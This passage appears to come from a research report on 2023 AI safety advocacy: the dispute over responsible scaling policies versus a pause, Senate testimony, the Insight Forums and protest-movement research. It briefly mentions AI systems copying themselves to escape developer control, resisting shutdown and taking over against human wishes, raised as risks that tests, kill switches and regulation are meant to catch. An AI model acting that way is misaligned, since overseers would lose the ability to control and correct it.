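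Leahy and Alfour based their claim about private beliefs on conversations that readers could not check. They singled out Christiano, whose silence they called the loudest. They wanted the Alignment Research Center and Open Philanthropy to announce in a press release that "in a sane world, all AGI progress should stop", and that otherwise there was a more than 10% chance that everyone would die. Safety researchers and leaders at the AI companies who agreed would repeat this publicly, and all of them would then work together against the organisations that were racing. People who spoke up would lose influence at first, but Leahy and Alfour expected the united group to gain far more time than any scaling policy could.

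### Asking for second best

The most popular reply to Leahy and Alfour's post rejected the word "lying". The commenter compared promoting scaling policies to campaigning for a minimum wage of $15 an hour when you would prefer $20 but think $15 has a better chance. The commenter argued that this would be dishonest only if the campaigner misrepresented that preference elsewhere. Someone could likewise believe that a perfect society would pause and still think scaling policies were worth promoting in this one.

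The objection succeeds against the general charge, because asking for the best thing one expects to get is ordinary politics. Another commenter, who worked in animal advocacy, doubted that other social movements would have got anywhere without it. But a demand for a $15 wage doesn't imply that $20 would be unreasonable, whereas the name "responsible scaling policy" suggests that a company can scale responsibly. Someone who supports such a policy but believes companies can't do that has more to explain than the wage campaigner.

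A third commenter asked whether most people at Open Philanthropy or on the companies' safety teams believed the proposed press release. If they did not, Leahy and Alfour had mistaken disagreement for cowardice, and their rule would encourage more such accusations. The rule would also have been hard to satisfy, since a person who denied wanting a stop could still be hiding that view. A more sympathetic reader thought the suspicion was understandable because Altman and Amodei had said less about the risk of extinction to senators than they had elsewhere.

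### Christiano's answer and the 1% problem

Christiano published his views on the same day as Leahy and Alfour's post. He was defending his own work, since he had designed much of the scaling policy approach. He wrote that a global, lasting and well-enforced pause that also halted production of some computing hardware would reduce the risk significantly more than scaling policies could. But he thought that the world was not united behind that goal and that the pause would have other large downsides, and he did not expect governments to agree to it without much clearer evidence of danger. He was unsure whether a pause in the West alone would help, because of foreign rivals and the compute overhang.

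Christiano did not want the public to settle for voluntary policies. He thought a competent government would regulate immediately, for instance by requiring better protections before anyone trained a larger model, or by limiting how fast training compute could grow. Some of those protections would take so long to build that requiring them would cause a pause. He backed scaling policies because he expected them to make such regulation easier, and wrote that he would have serious reservations if he expected them to make it harder.

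He estimated that very good scaling policies might cut the risk tenfold, but admitted that this would still leave a lot of risk. He also accepted that people could reasonably object to calling a company "responsible" if it imposed a 1% risk of extinction on everyone, and he was willing to change the policies' name.

Siméon Campos made the same objection more forcefully. He had spent about ten months working on AI standards with risk management specialists, and he wanted AI companies to use their methods. An engineer assessing a dangerous plant first decides how much risk is acceptable, then searches systematically for everything that could go wrong, estimates how likely each failure is, and adds protections until the total risk falls below the limit. For example, American regulators require that a nuclear reactor's core be damaged no more than once in 10,000 years.

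Scaling policies skipped the first step, setting an acceptable level of risk. Anthropic listed capabilities that would trigger stronger protections, but did not say what probability of catastrophe it would accept with those protections in place. Campos asked some forecasters and safety researchers he knew how likely a model at Anthropic's ASL-3 level was to cause human extinction in a given year. Several answers were above 1%, and the highest was 5%. An annual risk of 1% is a hundred times the American limit for core damage at a nuclear reactor, an accident that usually kills few people or none. He suggested "catastrophic scaling" as a more honest name than "responsible scaling".

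Campos's figures are weak evidence, since they come from a few acquaintances guessing about a kind of model that did not exist yet. He answered this sort of objection by saying that the nuclear industry had also begun with poor estimates and improved them with practice. He proposed that an independent panel with a range of views publish its own assessment of ASL-3 models. This would have forced supporters of scaling policies to say how much risk they were asking the public to accept, though it would not have produced a reliable number in 2023.

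Unlike Leahy and Alfour, Campos did not make an immediate stop his main demand. He would have welcomed a law imposing an extremely ambitious scaling policy, but he expected companies to lobby for a weak one and governments to be unable to tell the difference.

### What ARC Evals changed

On 26 October ARC Evals (later renamed METR) revised its description of scaling policies. In the September version, the team had called them one of the most promising ways to reduce the risk of a major catastrophe, and had said they should not unduly burden developers or prevent development when it was safe. It had listed the "pragmatic middle ground" as their first advantage. In the revised version, the team listed "broad appeal" first. It also said that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend them as a substitute for regulation, "now or in the future".

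METR explained the change in a footnote. Readers had worried that it seemed to recommend scaling policies instead of regulation, or conditional pauses instead of an immediate one, even if the world could reliably achieve an immediate global pause. METR did not endorse such a pause, because its staff disagreed. Campos had asked for a clearer distinction between voluntary commitments and public policy, and Karnofsky later told him that the edit had moved in that direction.

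The critics got much of the wording they wanted within about a month, but by then Michelle Donelan, Britain's technology secretary, and a California state senator were already using the term "responsible scaling."

### Karnofsky's preferred pause

Karnofsky joined the dispute later that week. He was married to Anthropic's president and, through her, had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Several people had asked him whether he favoured a pause, and he answered that if it were up to him, the world would pause now.

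The pause he wanted was broader than the one in the Future of Life Institute's letter. It would cover general improvements to AI, the production of the most useful chips, and new algorithms. It would end when developers knew how to advance some distance with negligible risk of catastrophe, and begin again before they went further. He thought the world might reasonably spend decades alternating between pauses and limited advances. He estimated a 10% to 90% chance that advanced AI, if developed fairly soon on the current path, would end up running the world against human wishes. Christiano's tenfold reduction would lower that to between 1% and 9%, which is no better than the level Campos called catastrophic.

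Karnofsky supported scaling policies anyway because he feared, as Belrose had warned in September, that a campaign for a full pause would produce a partial one. He said he would probably be glad of a partial pause if Congress, with broad public support, stopped training runs above the current level, even if other countries had not agreed and chip production continued. But he thought it would be harmful for a president to do this by executive order, with patchy enforcement and a successor likely to reverse it. He had little confidence in either judgement.

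Karnofsky called scaling policies a good compromise with people who held different views. Campos objected that the people Karnofsky had in mind were all less worried than he was, and that people who were more worried had rejected the compromise. Karnofsky replied that a compromise with people who wanted less caution was most likely to lead to progress. This was a reasonable way to win over companies and sceptical officials, but it meant that the best-known compromise of 2023 was not designed to unite AI safety advocates.

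### Whether they could have signed one demand

Once everyone had explained themselves, the ideals turned out to be closer than the campaigns.

| Author | Interests | Preferred outcome | What they promoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | Worked at Anthropic and helped to draft its policy | Sympathised with a stop but thought it unrealistic | Scaling policies, then laws to make them compulsory |
| Leahy and Alfour | Leahy ran Conjecture | An immediate stop | An immediate stop |
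| Christiano | Largely designed scaling policies | A global, enforced pause that included hardware | Scaling policies alongside regulation |
| Campos | Worked on AI standards | Proof that risks were below an agreed limit | Established risk-management methods |
| Karnofsky | Married to Anthropic's president | A global pause, possibly for decades | Scaling policies, then stricter regulation |

One critic in the comments on Hubinger's essay came close to stating a position both sides could share. The critic said they would have been more sympathetic if supporters of scaling policies had said that it would be great to have a moratorium, a global compute cap, a kill switch, a federal monitoring agency or a licensing regime, and that scaling policies might be nice in the meantime. Hubinger replied that he definitely agreed. But the critic had listed five different policies as alternatives, so the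 exchange didn't settle which one lawmakers should enact.

A more useful statement might have been that a global pause would be safest, and that until governments could agree on one, they should make developers stop at defined points of danger. By the end of the month, Christiano and Karnofsky had each published something like both claims. Campos might have signed if the stopping points came with limits on risk. Leahy and Alfour wanted the first claim, but would probably have seen the second as another way to make continued development acceptable. Amodei had just dismissed the first claim on a podcast, so supporters of scaling policies could have lost the goodwill of the companies they were trying to persuade if they had joined such a statement.

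Karnofsky's post is also a partial test of the idea that candour would bring people together. He had said nearly what Leahy and Alfour wanted Open Philanthropy to say, with a risk estimate that started at their 10%, but no common campaign followed. This suggests that hidden beliefs were not the main obstacle, although a personal post on a forum for insiders reaches far fewer people than a press release from a large funder.

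The remaining disagreements were about politics and trust. Hubinger believed that small victories create influence, but a critic of Karnofsky's post thought that political attention was scarce and that a mild proposal could use it up. The critic wrote that the British government was looking for something substantial to show the public, and that a weak policy from the companies might satisfy it. The critic also wanted more of the movement's talented people to work on public campaigns and fewer on scaling policies. Supporters of scaling policies trusted companies to improve them over time, whereas Campos thought the companies' record gave no reason to expect this without government intervention.

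Participants disagreed about what kind of pause the public would support. One commenter on Karnofsky's post argued that surveys showed considerable support for a strong global pause. Another replied that people might well support a pause on training but not the version Karnofsky preferred, which would wreck companies such as Nvidia and cost many jobs. The surveys were better evidence of public support for the simple demand campaigners were already making than for the pause that Christiano and Karnofsky thought would work.

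### The predictions, three years later

METR had hoped that more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong policy within a few months. Several companies did publish policies, starting with OpenAI in December 2023, though critics would dispute that these were reasonably strong. The rest of Hubinger's plan has been less successful.

At the start of 2025, a commenter looked back at *RSPs are pauses done right* and found it mostly reasonable, except that voluntary policies had never seemed likely to make companies pause until they were safe. The commenter thought the title was wrong about voluntary policies but could be roughly right about policies that governments enforced, preferably by international agreement. But the commenter no longer saw a likely way to get 80% of companies to adopt reasonable policies before AI became dangerous, or to get durable regulation even if they did.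 Anthropic had still not set out its requirements for ASL-4.

Hubinger replied that his post had emphasised regulation about as strongly as possible, since government action was the second step of his plan. He was right about the text, but the commenter answered that the title still gave a different impression. Readers had made much the same complaint about the ARC Evals page in 2023.

Karnofsky became more pessimistic about persuading the companies. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, he argued that too many developers did not want to slow down at all, whatever their rivals did. He expected that progress would slow only slightly if everyone who shared his worries left the industry. He still thought the risk could not become low without government policy. A later commenter on Hubinger's essay quoted Karnofsky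 as saying in the same interview that pausing regardless of what others did "was never the intent". Karnofsky repeated the point when Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026. Hubinger, however, had recommended scaling policies to campaigners as the right way to pause.

On regulation, both sides can claim some support. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky observed in February 2026 that much of the most promising legislation consisted of requiring companies to have something like a scaling policy, as Christiano and Hubinger had hoped. He also wrote that lawmakers had not come close to requiring a pause under any circumstances and found it much easier to require what companies already did, which is what the critics had feared. We can't know from this whether a united campaign for something stricter would have achieved more or resulted in no law at all.

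Campos's forecast about the companies' commitments has largely held up. He had warned that an exception for a company whose rivals were reckless would undermine the whole commitment, because every company considers itself one of the responsible ones. Anthropic included a narrow exception in 2023, widened it in 2024, and in 2026 adopted a policy without the general promise to pause. His acquaintances' estimates are harder to judge. Anthropic has sold models with ASL-3 protections since May 2025. Even if those models carried a 5% annual risk of extinction, the world would have had about a 93% chance of surviving until October 2026, so its survival is almost no evidence that the estimates were too high.

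If the campaigners had taken Hubinger's advice in 2023 and persuaded Anthropic to write their condition for resuming after a pause into its policy, Anthropic could have removed the condition in 2026. Only a law could have prevented that, and the campaigners would have needed lawmakers who knew what to put in it.

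## What lawmakers asked for and what advocates told them

Senators had been asking since the spring what they should put in a law. On 16 May 2023, two weeks before the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction, thirteen of them attended a hearing of the Senate subcommittee that Blumenthal chaired. The three witnesses did not represent AI safety advocates as a group. Altman represented OpenAI and wanted senators to think about the more powerful models to come. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, wanted rules about how people use AI. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University, had signed the pause letter, but he worried most about misinformation and unreliable chatbots. He said AI that could do most human work might be 50 years away.

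### Kennedy's question

According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses to say in plain English which two or three rules they would each make as king or queen for a day. He asked them to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI, that they might regulate it badly anyway, and that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might kill everybody.

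Montgomery began with transparency and governance. Kennedy interrupted to ask what she meant by transparency, who would do the governing, and which rules she had in mind. "This is your chance, folks, to tell us how to get this right," he said. Montgomery replied that Congress should define the riskiest uses of AI, as the European Union was doing, and perhaps ban some of them. She said companies should disclose their training data and how their models perform, and assess the impact of risky uses.

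Kennedy told Marcus not to "just use concepts", so Marcus proposed a safety review before any product reached about 100 million people, like the Food and Drug Administration's review of new medicines. He also wanted an agency that could monitor products after release and recall them, and public money for research on trustworthy AI. Kennedy wasn't sure he agreed with the safety review but called it "a good one".

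Altman's answer came closest to a design for a law. He proposed a new agency that would license any effort above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence. A model would have to pass specified tests before release, including one for whether it could copy itself and escape its developer's control, and independent experts would audit the results. When Kennedy asked whether he would be qualified to administer such rules, Altman said he loved his current job but offered to recommend people.

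### A licence and an agency

Lindsey Graham had already drawn much the same answer with yes-or-no questions. He pointed out that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a licence from a commission. He asked whether AI tools should need licences too, and whether an agency "more nimble and smarter than Congress" should oversee them. Altman agreed to both. Marcus supported an agency, and later described the safety case a developer should have to make to get a licence. Montgomery thought existing regulators could do the job, though she accepted that some tools might need a licence. Graham said he couldn't understand how she could oppose an agency for perhaps the most transformative technology ever.

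Even the disagreement over a new agency narrowed before the hearing ended. Cory Booker noted that there are several agencies for cars and asked Montgomery whether she could imagine the need for a specialised AI agency alongside existing ones. She said "absolutely". Peter Welch had concluded that Congress could not keep up with technology and needed an agency.

The senators had more trouble finding out what the agency would license. Jon Ossoff asked Altman to define the scope of a law. Altman said a compute threshold would be easiest and a capability threshold more accurate. When Ossoff asked which capabilities he meant, Altman said he would prefer to write to Ossoff's office later. Ossoff pressed him, and he named the ability to help create new biological agents and the ability to influence a person's behaviour or beliefs.

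GPT-4 might already have needed a licence under the second of these tests, since Marcus had just told the committee about research in which people's views shifted after they used an opinionated language model. Yet Altman had told Mazie Hirono that he did not want licensing for what models could do at the time.

Hirono was the most sceptical that licensing was practical. She could not imagine a scheme that would cover so vast a technology, and asked whether the witnesses meant an agency like those for trade or communications. Altman first gave the example of labelling AI-generated images. She answered, correctly, that requiring labels does not take a licensing scheme. She also told Montgomery that rules about uses would not be enough, because the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud.

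Blumenthal, who favoured tough enforcement, warned that Congress could create ten agencies and the companies' scientists would still "run circles around them" if the agencies lacked money and expertise. The witnesses offered even less on international rules. Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, asked how a world body could gain authority over everyone building AI. Marcus wanted such a body but said he was probably not the right person to answer that question. Altman mentioned the International Atomic Energy Agency and American influence over chip supplies.

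### The pause without a defender

Near the end of the hearing, Josh Hawley asked whether the people calling for a six-month moratorium were right. He thought they wanted to stop all AI development, but Marcus told him the letter covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4. When Hawley asked whether he endorsed the six months, Marcus said he had taken the letter "spiritually, not literally". He would rather delay releasing products to enormous numbers of people until the developers had made a good safety case.

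Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months. If so, a six-month pause starting that day would not have delayed its next big training run. He objected that nobody knew what would happen when the pause ended, and asked whether everyone would then pause for another six months. He wanted standards that a model had to meet rather than a pause of fixed length. He expected that OpenAI would one day find something it didn't understand and need to stop. This was the basic idea of a scaling policy, four months before Anthropic published the first one, but Altman did not say who would decide when to stop.

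Montgomery doubted that a pause was practical. Hawley asked her whether a pause wouldn't help people develop safety protocols, which was the letter's argument. None of the witnesses took up that argument, and Hawley moved on to his preferred remedy, letting people harmed by AI sue the companies.

Blumenthal himself then rejected a pause. He said the rest of the world would not wait, and that a "flat stop sign" would amount to sticking one's head in the sand. Booker said there would be no pause because no institution existed to enforce one. Marcus agreed that a pause was unrealistic, and said he had signed the open letter to draw attention to the problem.

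Blumenthal had put a memorandum from the Future of Life Institute into the record, but nobody from the institute was there to answer questions. The only signatory in the room had disowned the literal demand for a pause. A better advocate could have told Hawley what would end a pause and told Booker who might enforce one. It is less likely that any advocate could have persuaded Blumenthal, who objected that foreign rivals would continue. He would have had the same objection even if every AI safety advocate had supported a pause.

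### Ten weeks later

In May, Blumenthal quoted Altman's view that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Altman replied about jobs. When Marcus pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear, Altman said only that the technology could do "significant harm to the world". By the hearing of 25 July, Blumenthal was himself talking about human extinction and machines that resist being turned off.

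According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, he opened by calling for a move from general principles to specific, enforceable laws. He already had a list of proposals, including licences for companies doing high-risk development, testing and audits by outsiders, limits on certain uses, and transparency. His witnesses, Amodei, Bengio and Russell, had all signed the extinction statement. Only five senators attended, and Kennedy, Graham and Hirono, who had pressed for details in May, were absent.

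Amodei concentrated on biological weapons. Anthropic had spent six months studying the subject with specialists and found that current models could supply some of the missing steps in making a weapon, though unreliably. He expected a substantial risk that models would supply all of them within two or three years. He recommended that the United States:

- protect the AI supply chain, from chip-making equipment to the security of finished models
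- require new models to pass a rigorous set of safety tests before release, including tests by outside and government experts
- pay for research on how to test, because the science was in its infancy

He thought these measures would support one another. Controlling the supply chain would protect America's lead, which would give the government time to impose strict standards on American companies. Better measurement would keep those standards from becoming a formality.

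Bengio asked for licensing of people and organisations, duties to assess and reduce harm, independent audits, and restrictions on systems with unacceptable risks. He also wanted much more safety research and a network of secure laboratories, overseen by several countries, to develop defences against a rogue AI. He estimated that the right regulation could make a rogue AI a hundred times less likely, but he still wanted the laboratories because some people would break the rules. If one of the countries overseeing the laboratories stopped being democratic, the others could resist it.

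Russell supported outside testing, licensing, a national agency and an international body. He also supported a right to know whether one is dealing with a machine, a ban on algorithms that can decide to kill people, and a kill switch for systems that break into other computers or copy themselves. A system that broke the rules would come off the market until its developer could show it would never break them again. He hoped that the threat of going out of business would make companies build systems they understood. Developers could not excuse a violation by saying they were unable to prevent it.

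Hawley closed by asking for one or two things Congress should do immediately. Russell chose an agency and the removal of systems that broke the rules. Bengio endorsed Russell's answer and added that spending on safety should match spending on making AI more capable. Amodei chose testing and auditing. He was "very agnostic" about whether a new or existing agency ran the tests, but he wanted restraints in place by 2025 or 2026, and possibly 2024.

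These answers were closer than their wording suggests. Amodei did not ask for licences in the hearing, but a model that has to pass a test before release still needs somebody's permission. He described the best case as "basically prior restraint". All three also supported reporting dangerous incidents to the authorities and worried about companies publishing the weights of much larger models. Bengio suggested that the government could stop further releases of this kind, which was the closest anyone came that day to requesting an immediate halt.

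The witnesses still differed over training. Amodei's tests would prevent a company from releasing a dangerous model, but he did not ask senators for a law that would stop the company from training it. Bengio wanted to license the organisations, which could also restrict training. Neither Bengio nor Russell asked for a pause, though both had signed the letter calling for one. Blumenthal brought it up, saying he didn't think it would happen because AI development had become a gold rush, and nobody argued. A few minutes later Russell told him that Americans had slightly overstated the threat from China, whose developers had mostly built inferior copies of American systems. This partly answered the objection to a pause that Blumenthal had made in May, but neither man connected the two.

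### The Insight Forums

Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, thought ordinary hearings were not enough. With Senators Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young, he organised nine AI Insight Forums, which were closed meetings between senators and invited guests. The four, known as the Senate AI Working Group, counted more than 150 participants, including chip makers, start-ups, unions and civil rights leaders.

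Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, attended the forum on innovation on 24 October. He was one of 23 experts there and complained that lawmakers were too slow to deal with existential risks, according to the Washington Examiner's *Organizer of AI ‘pause’ letter warns Congress is not moving fast enough*. The other guests included the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and executives from the chip and payments industries, according to *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from Senator Schumer's office. The discussion covered research funding and immigration as well as safeguards (FedScoop, 2023). Schumer told the Senate the next day that everybody had agreed government must be involved (*Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks*). Tegmark and Andreessen could both accept that position because it left open what government should do.

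MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, attended the 6 December forum on "doomsday scenarios". Schumer planned to spend an hour on long-term risks and an hour on solutions (*Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, 2023). Participants could submit up to five pages beforehand. In *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (2023), Bourgon chose to argue why people should expect to lose control of the future to very capable AI. He also told the forum that the policy playbook of the past fifty years would not work for the coming general AI systems.

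*Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum* (Tegmark, 2023) had instead made five recommendations for American policy. Arguing that the danger was real and recommending remedies were both sensible choices. Senators who already accepted the danger, as Blumenthal seemed to by July, needed the remedies more than the argument, but those who doubted it had no reason to read a list of remedies. In December the advocates still had to argue that the danger was real, because some of the other guests were there to contradict them.

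Ng (2023), in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, called fears of catastrophe vastly overhyped. In her *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, criticised talk of developers playing God. Janet Haven, who runs a research institute that studies technology's effects on society, advised that the best way to deal with theoretical future risks was to deal with the harm AI was already doing (Data & Society, 2023). She asked for enforceable rules on accountability, civil rights and data protection, and for people to have the option not to use AI.

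Bengio and Russell also submitted statements. *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) begins with the speed of progress and gives the example of 2019's most advanced model, which could not reliably count to ten. *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023) draws partly on his July testimony to Blumenthal's subcommittee.

Bourgon told the press that participants generally acknowledged a need to act on both near-term problems, such as election misinformation, and superintelligence. But the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence* reported that they were divided over how seriously to take the existential threat. In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, Schumer (2023) listed points he thought everyone could agree on, including that competition from open-source developers could help make AI safer, provided the leading companies took a more modular approach. That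 is hard to reconcile with what Bengio had said in July about releasing large models.

### What the British government wanted

The British government made a simpler request before the Bletchley summit. It invited leading AI companies to publish their safety policies and listed nine practices such a policy might cover. The first was "responsible capability scaling", a name close to the one ARC Evals and Anthropic had given their own idea. Companies could comply within weeks, which would give ministers published policies to present at the summit.

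In his prepared remarks at the summit, Amodei presented Anthropic's scaling policy as a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it. He hoped companies would improve on one another's policies and governments would turn the best parts into mandatory testing and audits. So he kept to what he told senators in July but added a stage in which companies set their own rules.

Campaigners such as PauseAI, Miotti and Wasil wanted governments to agree on a treaty limiting training instead. Governments could not have completed a treaty at a two-day meeting, but they could have started negotiating one. Scaling policies therefore competed more directly with a halt in Britain than in the Senate, where both hearings took place before scaling policies existed.

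### The requests compared

| Speaker | Forum | Specific request | What it meant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montgomery (IBM) | Senate hearing, 16 May | Define and restrict the riskiest uses; disclosure and impact assessments | Testing, for particular uses |
| Marcus | Senate hearing, 16 May | Safety review before mass release; an agency with power to recall products | Permission and testing |
| Altman (OpenAI) | Senate hearing, 16 May | An agency to issue and revoke licences; capability tests; independent audits | Permission and testing |
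| Amodei (Anthropic) | Senate hearing, 25 July | Compulsory tests before release; a secure supply chain | Testing, with permission implied |
| Bengio | Senate hearing, 25 July | Licences, audits and international safety research | Permission and testing |
| Russell | Senate hearing, 25 July | An agency; kill switches; removal of systems that break the rules | Permission, and a halt after a violation |
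| Haven (Data & Society) | Insight Forum, 6 December | Enforceable protections against present harms | Compulsory rules for present uses |
| Amodei (Anthropic) | Bletchley, November | Company scaling policies, then laws based on them | Voluntary rules first, then testing |
| Miotti and Wasil | Published proposals, 2023 | A treaty that caps training compute | Halting |

Taken alone, the two hearing records show a fair amount of agreement. Almost every witness wanted people outside the company to check powerful models before release, and a public body that could act against a bad one. Although Altman and Amodei ran competing companies, most of what they, Bengio and Russell requested could have fitted into one bill. The framework that Blumenthal and Hawley published in September included much of it.

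The witnesses agreed least on the details a bill would have had to specify. Nobody at the hearings gave a compute threshold, and they did not settle whether a developer would need permission to train a model or only to release it. They said even less about the standard of proof. Under Russell's rule, a company that could not show its model was safe could not sell it. Altman wanted models to meet stated performance thresholds, so the result would depend on who set them and how high. Montgomery and Haven wanted Congress to regulate something else, the uses and harms of existing AI, but a senator could have supported both their proposals and a law on frontier models.

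The main conflict was between the witnesses and supporters of a compute cap, who did not testify at the hearings. A cap would have forbidden training runs that the agency Altman proposed might have licensed. The tests Amodei proposed would have examined such a model only after it existed. Senators heard about a cap mainly from colleagues who had already dismissed it.

### What the senators found wanting

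Kennedy complained that the witnesses were vague, but no senator in either hearing complained that they contradicted one another. Hirono wanted to know what a licensing scheme would look like, and Graham was baffled only by IBM's testimony. At the end of the May hearing, Blumenthal said that it had succeeded in raising the hard questions but had not answered them. In July he criticized the voluntary commitments that seven companies had just given the White House as unspecific and unenforceable. The senators made these remarks in public, facing the witnesses, so the remarks are a poor guide to what senators or their staff said afterwards.

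The senators were harsher about Congress. Durbin said the Senate was designed to slow things down, and he wasn't sure it could respond quickly or expertly enough. Amy Klobuchar feared that senators' bipartisan interest would turn into partisanship and inaction if they did not act soon. Hawley said in July that in his time in the Senate he had heard a lot of talk about dealing with the big technology companies but had seen "absolutely zero movement" to bring meaningful legislation to a vote. He asked whether the leaders of either party would be willing to act.

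## How a divided demand could cost a movement influence

Division can reduce a movement's influence even if no politician remarks on it, and no senator complained in public that the witnesses contradicted one another. Lawmakers may take less notice of advocates who want different things. Quarrels can use up time and money, and Congress may be ready to act before the advocates have agreed on a text. Sociologists and political scientists have studied these possibilities, and also whether division can help a movement by making its moderates look more reasonable than its extremists. Very little of their research is about AI, so it applies here only if the AI safety advocates of 2023 resembled the people in the studies.

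### What politicians make of a divided protest

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment on politicians in office. In the spring of 2015, Wouters and Walgrave showed 269 Belgian politicians, including 12 ministers and six party leaders, fictional television reports about a march for a clearer and more humane asylum procedure. Of the politicians they approached, 65% took part. The experiment, published in *Demonstrating Power* (2017), tested the sociologist Charles Tilly's idea that protesters impress the powerful when they appear worthy, united, numerous and committed.

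Each politician watched two one-minute reports that were opposites in every respect. After each one, they rated from 0 to 10 how important they found the issue, how far they agreed with the marchers, and how willing they were to consider acting on it, such as by asking a question in parliament. The last three columns show how many points the strong version added.

| Feature | Weak version | Strong version | Importance | Agreement | Intended action |
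|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unity | Some marchers want a better asylum policy, others peace in Syria | Everyone has the same message | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Numbers | About 500, fewer than expected | Over 5,000, more than expected | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Worthiness | Broken shop windows and arrests | A calm, peaceful march | No clear effect | 0.38 | No clear effect |
| Commitment | No further protest planned | Second march in ten days, another planned | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |

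Unity increased the marchers' influence on politicians about as much as a tenfold increase in crowd size. Both effects were small compared with that of the politicians' existing views. Specialists in asylum policy scored 2.3 points higher on intended action than other politicians, more than six times the effect of unity. But politicians on the left and right responded to unity in much the same way. Wouters and Walgrave also expected protest to matter more on newer issues, where opinions are less settled, and AI was a newer issue in 2023.

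The marchers were divided in a different way from AI safety advocates. Some marchers had added a second cause, peace in Syria, but none of them opposed a better asylum procedure. AI safety advocates agreed on the cause but wanted rival remedies. A closer test would show politicians a march in which half the crowd wanted faster asylum decisions and the other half wanted no decisions until the government had written new rules. The effect of the division might be larger, because a politician who chose one remedy would disappoint everyone who wanted the other. It might also be smaller, since the whole crowd would still be asking for action on the same problem.

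Politicians also read a demonstration as a sign of what voters want. The result would apply to AI safety advocates only if lawmakers saw them as one group speaking for part of the public and noticed that its members disagreed. Senators in 2023 mostly met them as expert witnesses, who are expected to have their own opinions. Wouters and Walgrave suggested that politicians might judge interest groups by other things, such as how useful their policy information is.

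A clear demand can help even if other people are demanding something else. Leuschner (2024), in *Experimental Evidence from Belgium on Local Politicians’ Engagement with Protests*, argued that politicians respond to protests they expect their voters to support. She assumed these would be peaceful, large and actionable, meaning that the politician could do something about the demand. In her experiment with 1,003 local politicians, peaceful protests got the most responsive reactions. Altman's May 2023 proposal for a licensing agency was closer to being actionable than a pause that no institution could enforce, whether or not the pause campaigners agreed with him.

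### Splits and single issues

The classic evidence on divided movements comes from William Gamson's *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975). Gamson randomly sampled 53 of the hundreds of American protest groups active between 1800 and 1945. According to Abigail Fuller's summary, 49% won most or all of the new advantages they sought, and groups that split internally were less likely to succeed. A 1992 reanalysis by Frey and colleagues confirmed this.

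Gamson also found that groups with a single issue did better than groups with several, as Wouters and Walgrave note. They cite two later studies with similar findings. Cress and Snow (2000) found that campaigns for the homeless achieved more when they explained the problem coherently, and Fassiotto and Soule (2015) found that women's protests with a focused message were more likely to get attention from Congress.

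It is hard to establish causes from 53 groups. Failure may cause splits as well as result from them, because a losing group has more to quarrel about. Jack Goldstone reanalysed Gamson's data in 1980 and argued that a group's organisation and tactics made little difference to whether it succeeded, and that national crises did more to determine when. Steedly and Foley (1979), in *The success of protest groups*, thought the group's characteristics mattered. In their analysis, groups with many strong alliances tended to do better than groups fighting alone, and groups that threatened to replace or destroy established ones usually failed.

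If that last result from Gamson's groups is any guide, advocates who united behind a total stop in 2023 would still have been making the kind of demand that usually fails. A total stop would have threatened the main business of several large companies, while a licence would have let them carry on under conditions.

The findings about splits also concern organisations that broke apart. A union or a party that splits loses members, money and leaders. In 2023 Yudkowsky, Altman and Christiano worked for three separate organisations, so they could not split in this sense. Ghaziani and Kretschmer (2019), in *Infighting and Insurrection*, describe infighting as what comes before a factional split, but write that disagreements do not make one inevitable. For Gamson's result to apply, the advocates' arguments would have had to do comparable damage, such as causing donors to stop giving or staff to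 spend their time answering allies instead of drafting laws. The dispute of October 2023 took up some of the time of the people who had designed the scaling policies, but none of the main organisations broke up over it.

The advocates also had a single issue already. Gamson's comparison implies that a group campaigning only about extinction might do better than one that also campaigned about copyright and deepfakes, but it doesn't show whether people with one issue do worse when they propose three remedies.

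Academics who study protest tend to think division is harmful. In Apollo Surveys' *Social Change and Protests* (2023), they named infighting and a lack of clear political objectives as the most important internal threats to a movement's success. The survey is a useful summary of expert opinion, but that opinion is presumably based in part on the same studies.

A movement's success is also hard to measure. *The Outcomes of Social Movements*, a textbook chapter, points out that factions within a movement may disagree about its goals. A federal licence to train frontier models would have been a victory for Altman, but Yudkowsky might have regarded it as permission to keep training them. Anyone who says that division cost the movement influence therefore has to specify which faction lost it.

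### Coalitions

Separate organisations can still campaign together for one policy, in what political scientists call a lobbying coalition. This is a better model for the AI safety advocates than a single protest group. Dodyk's *An Informational Theory of Lobbying Coalitions* reports that most lobbyists consider coalitions critical to influence. But early studies found either no link between coalitions and success or a negative one, so later researchers asked which coalitions work.

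Agreement among advocates appears to increase their influence, at least with regulators. David Nelson and Susan Webb Yackee (2012) found that coalitions could influence American federal agencies' rules when their members showed consensus and could supply technical information. In *Influence and the Administrative Process*, Haeder and Yackee (2015) studied more than 1,500 regulations that the president's budget office had reviewed before they took effect, and found that lobbying was associated with changes to the rules. They had predicted that lobbying would be most influential when the groups agreed.

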